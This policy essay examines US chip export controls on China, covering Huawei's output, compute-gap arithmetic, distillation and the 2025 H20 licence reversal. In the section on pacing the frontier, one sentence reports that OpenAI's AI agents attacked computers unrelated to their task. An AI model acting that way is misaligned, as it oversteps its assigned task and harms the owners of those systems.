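Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep China from buying them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines and builds up a fine pattern by printing several coarser ones over each other. BIS intended its 2022 rule to stop China from making chips more advanced than the 14- or 16-nanometre generation. But by September 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made with the older machines.

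The method works, but it is expensive. According to the Asia Society essay, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC and yields about a third as many usable chips per batch. Nvidia's newest chips, which TSMC makes, have about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC can achieve, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

In December 2024 BIS extended the tool controls to foreign-made machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. It exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without this memory, an AI chip can still calculate quickly but often has to wait for data.

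Chinese companies had prepared for both restrictions. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), an interview held the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, Patel said that China's share of some toolmakers' sales had risen from around 30% to as much as 49%. Greg Allen of CSIS estimated in the same interview that Chinese buyers had stockpiled three to five years' worth of equipment. BIS gave sellers until 31 December to comply with the memory controls, which left several more weeks for shipments. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips, and expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

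BIS also left a gap in its controls on Chinese memory makers. In 2022 it restricted tools for making memory at 18 nanometres or below, and Patel said the Chinese company CXMT responded by relabelling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. BIS wrote a more precise definition in December 2024 but did not put CXMT on the Entity List. CXMT is now Huawei's main domestic source of high-bandwidth memory.

### How much can Huawei make?

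Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in compute is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. In total processing performance, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% in Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei.

McGuire reached similar figures in late 2025 with a simpler method. Even when he doubled his central estimate of Huawei's output, it came to 5% of Nvidia's compute in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

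Other figures look better for China because they measure different things. DIGITIMES (2026), a trade publication, expects Chinese companies to have about 13% of the world market for high-end AI chips this year, but it counts chips shipped regardless of speed and includes Huawei's Chinese competitors. The research firm Bernstein put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting. That may be higher than Epoch AI's figure because Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's.

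These numbers are all consistent with a relative cap on chip supply, because China makes a small fraction of what American companies make. They are much less consistent with an absolute cap. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to nearly nine clusters of 100,000 H200s.

Huawei's output could also grow quickly. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their production of advanced silicon wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, World Journal reports. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for more than 120 such clusters. That would still be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

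The U.S. government can also undo much of this limit by allowing chip sales to China. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,000 H200-class chips. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, the chips would have roughly equalled Huawei's output for the year.

### The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

Before January 2026, when the H200 rule set a 50% volume limit, BIS had explicitly limited the number of chips only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, whose quotas applied to countries other than China. As Heim explained on ChinaTalk, the United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China and other adversaries still could not buy chips above the thresholds. For most other countries, BIS set a quota of about 50,000 H100s each, or roughly 790 million TPP. A buyer could get up to 1,700 H100s under an exception, and companies that met BIS's security conditions could apply to exceed the quota.

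Heim noted that the rule did not address remote access, so a Chinese developer could still have rented whatever chips a country such as Malaysia had.

BIS never enforced the quotas, but a country's quota of 50,000 H100s would also have been large enough to train a model that BIS considered worth controlling. The rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly available model had then reached. If a developer got 40% of the H100's 989.5 trillion operations a second in practice, 50,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about two months.

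### From compute to capability

Even a strict limit on compute would not set a lasting ceiling on capability, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. It falls as developers improve their algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined models' test scores with estimates of their training compute, and found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

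A country that is catching up may gain even faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to reach a level someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the piece was also posted, objected that the result was driven by a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore easily match them with less. The objection is a good reason not to use 60 as a general rate, but a follower can still take advantage of a leader's inefficiency.

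Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and the United States holds every Chinese developer to a tenth of that. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the smaller amount will be enough after 15 months, or after ten months if it falls 16-fold. Even at the slower rate, the United States would have to cut Chinese developers' compute to a sixth of its previous level every year to keep the capability out of reach. A developer with 100,000 H200s would have to be left with fewer than 17,000 after one year and fewer than 3,000 after two. Export controls can't do this because they restrict the supply of new chips but don't remove chips already in use.

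Algorithms are also a large part of recent progress at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

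A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40% of its top speed could do 10^26 operations in about a month. Chinese companies therefore have, or can soon get, enough compute for training runs as large as those behind some of the world's best models. This weakens one of McGuire's arguments for the controls, that China will fall behind because the compute needed for a frontier training run grows more than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate may also be too low, since Kaplan wrote that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses.

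Having enough chips does not guarantee a successful training run. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, which Huawei can work on without American permission.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his view of algorithms, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. They test many ideas in smaller training runs before a large one, so the final run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute. If this is right, a shortage of chips also slows the discovery of ways to manage with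 fewer chips.

Limiting compute for research does more to keep Chinese AI behind American AI (a relative cap) than to hold it below a fixed level (an absolute cap). An American lab with 25 times the compute of a Chinese one can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If it does, the American lead could grow, because the lab could also run more AI researchers. But Chinese developers don't have to discover every method themselves. They can read papers and hire people who know how American labs work, then use the methods on whatever chips they have.

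They can also copy from the models directly through distillation. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive discoveries, so the copier needs only access to the outputs and enough compute for a smaller training run. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around rules based on training compute. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since the copier depends on someone else's stronger model. The government or the labs would have to control who can use American models to prevent it, which chip rules don't do.

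Chip controls are more effective at limiting how much AI a country can run. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had to cut daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier level after demand overwhelmed its servers, according to the Asia Society essay. A country with 25 times as much compute and equally efficient models can serve about 25 times as many users, or run 25 times as many AI agents at once.

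A chip limit does much less to stop someone from running a single copy of a model. DeepSeek's V4 has up to 1 trillion weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H200s. An official who worries that China might deploy hundreds of thousands of AI agents in a war has good reason to limit its chips. But a chip limit offers little protection against a small team using an existing Chinese model to design a pathogen, because the team needs only one server.

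## What is the case for slowing China, and how much time would it buy?

A government that can't hold Chinese AI below a ceiling may still be able to make it arrive later. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Compute limits how fast a country can improve its AI and how much of it the country can run.
2. Export controls make compute scarcer and dearer in China.
3. A delay of months or years has lasting value.

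There is decent evidence for the first two. The third depends on what AI will be able to do over the next few years, and most of the serious disagreement is about that.

### Does compute set the pace?

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS argues that compute should be the main measure of the contest between the United States and China. On this view, Washington widens the compute gap by restricting China's chip supply, and American companies widen it by building data centres as fast as they can. The compute gap is the ratio of the compute available to U.S. firms to that available to Chinese firms.

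Better methods narrow the gap in effective compute between Chinese and American labs only if they help the Chinese labs more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as evidence that clever developers can make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's engineers built a competitive model cheaply by managing memory better and training on synthetic data, but American developers can use the same techniques. If a new method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, a lab with a tenth of the chips still has a tenth of the effective compute.

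Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper considers how a lab in Zhipu's position might compensate. The lab could invent better methods, but a richer lab can test more ideas. It could copy other people's methods, as academics did when they nearly reproduced the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, but richer labs copy too, and a new training run takes months. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, favours the poorer lab most. Epoch AI guesses that it helps as much as having several times as much compute, but probably less than ten times.

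Distillation also works less well on small models. When developers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the copy scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%. A copy with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. A company that relies on distillation therefore still needs enough chips to train and run a fairly large model.

Losing access to advanced chips has also reportedly led Zhipu to delay its releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites Reuters.

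### Do the controls make compute scarcer in China?

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but has only about 16 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Imports explain much of the difference. Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027. This year they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits.

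The controls have more effect on what China can make. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Enforcement can also reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, its government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

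*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that smuggled chips are a poor basis for large training clusters because they arrive in small, irregular batches at high prices. Many shipments probably are small and irregular, but smugglers have also filled orders worth more than $100 million. The price argument is sounder, since every smuggler and middleman takes a cut.

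In testimony to a House committee, Chan attributed Chinese developers' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without controls, they would not buy as many chips as their American competitors, so the controls account for only part of the gap in compute.

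### From a compute gap to a delay

To convert a compute gap into time, we need to know how fast effective compute grows, counting both extra chips and better methods. Suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year in both countries, and American developers have *G* times as much as Chinese ones. China is then where the United States was *L* years ago, where *L* is the time effective compute takes to grow *G*-fold:

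g^L = G

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

We can get a growth factor from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. IFP reckons that a 16-fold compute gap should produce a lead of about 13 months. For that to be right, effective compute must grow about 13-fold a year. A fourfold gap then gives:

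ln 4 ÷ ln 13 = 1.39 ÷ 2.56 = 0.54 years, or about 6.5 months

The growth factor depends on how quickly American methods reach Chinese labs. If each year the compute in frontier training runs grows fourfold and better algorithms make it six times as effective, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The factor is 24 if Chinese labs learn every American method immediately. If methods reach China as late as the compute does, the factor is only four, and the lag is longer.

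| Compute gap | Lag at 4-fold growth | Lag at 13-fold growth | Lag at 24-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 24 months | 13 months | 10 months |

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, close to the range in the table.

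Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of time, about three months at 13-fold growth. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 sales, would double the gap in 2027. By this formula, that would add about three months to China's lag. A sale that raised China's total compute by a quarter would shorten the lag by about one month. If the controls worked so well that the fiftyfold gap in production became a fiftyfold gap in use, the lag would be about 18 months instead of 13.

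These figures give the whole lag, including the part that the controls didn't cause. To find how much the controls added, we divide the compute gap by what it would have been without them. If American firms would have had four times as much compute as Chinese firms anyway, because they are richer, then the controls widened the gap from four times to 16 times. That is another factor of four, so the controls added 6.5 of the 13 months.

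### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is distillation. IFP estimates that it cuts Chinese developers' lag by about 6.5 months, half the lead that American compute should produce. The remaining lag is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured. In the formula, halving the lag has the same effect as cutting the compute gap from 16-fold to fourfold, so distillation helps China as much as quadrupling its chips would.

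American labs may therefore be able to buy more time by protecting their models than BIS can by tightening chip rules. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, distillers can still record the code it writes and the actions it takes.

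The formula also uses national totals, although a single lab trains each model. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but it considers these totals less important than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips. If the United States had 16 times as much compute and split it evenly among four labs, while China put everything into one, the Chinese lab would have a quarter as much compute as each American rival. It would then trail by 6.5 months instead of 13. CSIS expects pooling chips in one lab to fail as a strategy once a single training run needs millions of them. Training runs may take longer to reach that size than CSIS thought, given how little compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

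Growth rates may also differ between the two countries. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the capabilities of another, which depends on how fast the follower is growing. If Chinese effective compute grew only eightfold a year, China would need 16 months to make up a 16-fold gap with today's American level, even though the United States reached China's present level only 13 months ago.

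Finally, the formula covers how good a country's models are but not how many copies the country can run, which depends on its total compute even if its models lag only slightly.

### A military edge

Even a short delay could matter if the armed forces can use a new model quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a former Biden security official now at Anthropic argues that Chinese cloud companies already provide computing and cybersecurity services to China's security agencies, and will provide AI in the same way. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Anthropic's chief executive says he expects very powerful AI to help control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

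The value of a delay depends on what the model is used for. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to an attacker on the day it comes out. If an American lab has such a model six months before a Chinese one, software companies have six months to find and repair the flaws, and the repairs still protect them after the Chinese lab catches up. A drone takes years to design, test and buy, so its makers may gain little from having a better model six months early.

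China may also put its models to use faster than the United States. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind and building them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. If that works, China could have the stronger military despite its weaker models, and the lag between the two countries' best models would be a poor measure of military advantage. A shortage of chips would still limit how much AI China's military could run.

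### A decisive lead

The argument for delay becomes much stronger if AI starts to improve itself. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, because labs have used AI for years to write code and get more out of their chips. At the far end, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group says is not yet possible but may be near.

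Under those conditions, a small lead could grow. The leading lab would use its best model to develop a better one, which would then do the research faster. It would also have more chips to run these models on. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Faster progress also makes each month of lead a bigger advantage. At 13-fold annual growth, a 6.5-month lead gives the leader four times as much effective compute as the follower. If automated research raised growth to 100-fold a year, the same lead would give it about 12 times as much.

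Supporters of tight controls argue that the delay only has to last until the United States has built AI powerful enough to be decisive. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

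The case for slowing China therefore depends heavily on when AI capability surges. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, concedes that China will be in a strong position if the surge doesn't come until the 2030s, because by then it may be making far more of its own chips.

A lead also has to survive the theft of the leading model's weights. And the leader has to turn its advantage into something that lasts, such as secure networks or better weapons, before the follower catches up. If recursive self-improvement runs into limits after a few months, the follower may reach the same limits soon afterwards.

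### Slowing China so that America can slow down

The American government could also use a lead to make AI safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies improve their models more slowly, so that they have time to understand and control them. Amodei wrote it in September, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, and because he thought recursive self-improvement had begun. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk.

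Competition from China limits how much American companies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The controls would slow China too, so that American companies could slow down without falling behind.

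With a lead of about seven months, American labs couldn't pause for a year and stay ahead unless China slowed too. Under the formula, at 13-fold annual growth, a one-year lead requires a 13-fold gap in effective compute, after allowing for distillation, and a two-year lead requires a 169-fold gap. No plausible chip rule would produce a 169-fold gap. But if both countries' progress slowed, the same gap would give a longer lead. At fourfold annual growth, a 16-fold gap is a two-year lead.

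China might slow somewhat even without new controls. ChinaTalk argues that its labs depend on following American ones, by distilling their models, reusing their methods and buying similar training data later for less. If American labs held back each new model for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limiting American compute would shrink the U.S. lead more than delaying releases would, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. If ChinaTalk is right, the United States doesn't have to wait for tighter controls to widen the gap before it slows its own AI development somewhat.

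Qian objects that nobody will say how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her they wanted stricter controls so that the United States could feel comfortable slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead it needed to be. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead also didn't specify a sufficient lead. If the required lead keeps growing, the United States will never slow down to make time for safety.

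*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race that casts doubt on chip controls as a way to end the race. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. This ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The model leaves open whether a cut could buy time until then, which is what Amodei wants from it. But the controls could make it harder to persuade China of the danger. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

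*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Anthropic leads the race and is preparing to go public, so Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that preserve the present order. That is a good reason to check his claims, especially about which companies should set the pace, but it has less bearing on whether a Chinese lead would make pacing impossible.

Parallel slowing is not the government's stated aim. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who wants American AI to advance as fast as possible can still want to slow Chinese AI, but for other reasons.

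### What if superintelligence isn't close?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the case for looser controls. It starts from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argued that the right policy depends partly on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is near, delaying China by a few years could decide the contest. If it isn't, strict controls leave the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers instead of American ones, in return for a lead that China can later close.

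The conditional argument is reasonable, but recent progress contradicts Brookings' other claim, made in February, that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". On an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That 14-point rise in nine months is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's best model at the time of GPT-5.2's score. Progress had already been speeding up when Brookings made its claim. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

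Brookings made a better point when it argued that larger training runs on more text no longer explain most AI progress. But the newer techniques also need chips. American labs now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Fast progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, so someone could still accept the Brookings conditional and favour looser controls, but they would need a different reason to think there is plenty of time.

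### Does a delay make China self-reliant?

Opponents of the controls say that slowing China now will hurt the United States later. They argue that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and practice. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to cut off the supply. People who favor selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers have the same worry.

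FDD replies that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. The American chip controls began to take shape only after 2019.

These dates show that the controls didn't create the policy, but the controls could still have affected it, because a government can want domestic chips before companies are willing to buy them. Tencent had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while it could get Nvidia's chips. China's response when chips were on offer is stronger evidence for FDD's view. After the United States approved H200 sales in January, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying to protect its own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. If Beijing restricts purchases even when Washington doesn't, loosening the controls will do less to keep China dependent.

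The controls also make self-reliance harder, since they cover the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. So they increase China's demand for its own chips while reducing its ability to make them. The second effect is probably stronger for the next few years. Over a decade or more, Chinese toolmakers may solve the problems that now hold Huawei back, and then the extra demand would matter more. Someone who expects AI to decide the contest by 2030 can accept that risk more easily than someone who expects the contest to last until 2040.

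### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried to slow a rival's technology before. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that kept lists of banned goods, including computers and machine tools.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that Cold War export controls on the Soviet Union probably caused some delay. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that they were "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch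 up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

Companies also broke the controls. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of the rules. The Soviet Union was a dangerous military opponent for four decades, even where its technology lagged.

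CoCom's record therefore supports the claim that export controls can slow a rival, but gives little reason to hope they can cap one. Applying that record to China is harder. The article attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that couldn't absorb the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies are good at adapting foreign technology and building on it. On the other hand, only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the allies have fewer sellers to police than CoCom did. Mountain's figure of two to five years reflects the Soviet Union's own failings as well as the controls, so it is a poor estimate of how long controls alone could delay China.

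## What is the case for selling chips to keep China dependent?

Some officials in the second Trump administration wanted to sell China more chips so that its developers would keep using American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this most bluntly in a CNBC interview on 15 July 2025, when he said he wanted to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). The stack is everything a developer builds on, from the chips up to the software that runs on them.

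### Why sales might create dependence

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which turns the model's design into arithmetic. On Nvidia's chips, the framework passes that arithmetic to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which natively supports Huawei's framework, MindSpore. A company that moves from CUDA to CANN has to adapt its code, retest it and work out how to make it fast. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with industry funding, argues that the resulting delays tie developers to the platform they already use. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* adds that developers who switch to Huawei may not want to switch back, which makes early sales more valuable than late ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors on Nvidia's *Q1 2026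 Earnings Call* (28 May 2025) that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI".

Sales could also weaken Huawei, since a chipmaker relies on its customers to fund its next design and find faults in its software. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument on the same day as Lutnick's interview, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Wccftech quotes him as saying that by selling a less capable chip, "we can deprive Huawei of the market share in China".

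AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports that Huang had already said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. But Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China. The market grew so fast that Nvidia could lose share while selling far more, and some of Huawei's new customers may have been companies that couldn't get enough chips from Nvidia.

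ITIF also argues that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This is the weakest part of the case, at least for Nvidia. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales, about a tenth of its revenue. It spent $4 billion on research and returned $14.3 billion to shareholders, so it doesn't need Chinese sales to fund its research, though a smaller chipmaker might.

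Finally, dependence lets the United States threaten to cut off sales later. *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who complained that the controls gave everyone in China a reason to "remove the point of leverage". But the chips already in China would keep running if Washington stopped sales, so the threat would work best while Chinese companies needed to expand quickly and couldn't get enough chips at home.

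### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under the 2023 limits on arithmetic speed, so the new requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or data links. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025), and on 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company couldn't cut the design down any further to comply.

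Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

On 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for permission to sell the chips there. He had asked for 20%, but Huang negotiated him down, according to Ruwitch (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip. But on 27 August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had shipped nothing under its new licences. Officials had told the company that they expected the 15%, but they hadn't published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay,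 Fortune (2025) reported.

By then, Beijing was discouraging purchases. In July, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to access or control the chip remotely, and Nvidia said there were none. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting" and pressed companies harder to avoid the chip. ITIF says the Chinese government decided in September to ban Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products.

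We can't learn much from this about whether H20s would have kept Chinese developers on CUDA, because Beijing stepped in before the licensed chips could have any effect. But a policy of dependence works only if the buyer's government allows the purchases and the seller is reliable. In August 2025, a manager at Tencent or Alibaba choosing between CUDA and CANN had just seen Washington stop the supply without notice and restart it three months later, which was a new reason to take on the work of switching to CANN.

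### Why did Washington reverse itself?

Officials explained the July reversal in several ways on the same day. Besides talking about addiction, Lutnick said "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", The Japan Times reported. He meant magnets made with rare earths, metals whose export China had restricted. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two governments had negotiated a truce on tariffs and trade.

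These reasons would lead officials to do different things, so we can compare them with what happened.

| Reason to sell | What it would lead officials to do | What they did with the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep developers dependent | Supply chips steadily and cheaply | Stopped sales in April, promised licences in July, asked for a share of revenue in August |
| Steer chips to civilian use | Approve civilian buyers and check where the chips go | Licensed companies that weren't on the Entity List |
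| Win trade concessions | Hold chips back until China gives something | Offered to lift the controls in return for rare earth magnets |
| Raise money | Charge as much as the trade will bear | Asked for 20%, settled for 15%, published no regulation |

The evidence for trade bargaining is the strongest. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reports that on 23 July Lutnick openly described the offer on magnets. He also said Trump had decided that China could buy the chips "if things are going well with China". That condition concerns relations between the two governments, not what Chinese developers build or whose software they use.

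Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had consistently denied using export controls for economic leverage. Lutnick and Bessent's account undermined that position, so they had a reason not to give it. That makes it more believable, although they may also have wanted credit for a trade deal.

The U.S. government had just made a similar trade with another technology. In May it restricted exports of chip design software to retaliate for China's limits on rare earths. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales.

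Bessent's account is not entirely consistent. In June he told Congress there was no quid pro quo and said the administration had "done just the opposite" of easing chip controls. Perhaps he was protecting an unfinished deal, or perhaps in July he exaggerated the H20's role. When an interviewer pressed him, he said "it was all part of a mosaic".

The dependence argument probably helped make the concession look harmless. Bessent said in August that the H20 controls were negotiable because the chip raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). An official who thinks that H20 sales hurt Huawei loses nothing by giving up the controls. But he would want the sales anyway, so he shouldn't need magnets in return. Beijing had good reason to notice that officials were presenting the same sales both as a concession to China and as a way to keep it dependent.

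Some officials did believe in dependence for its own sake, since they kept using the argument after the magnets deal. In December 2025 they told Albergotti that selling the H200 would keep approved Chinese buyers "hooked" on American technology and distract them from building their own.

Revenue is less likely to have driven the decision. Nvidia was assured of licences about four weeks before Trump confirmed the government's 15% share of sales. The sums were also small. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. Bessent said the money could help pay down the national debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025), but the debt was about $37 trillion.

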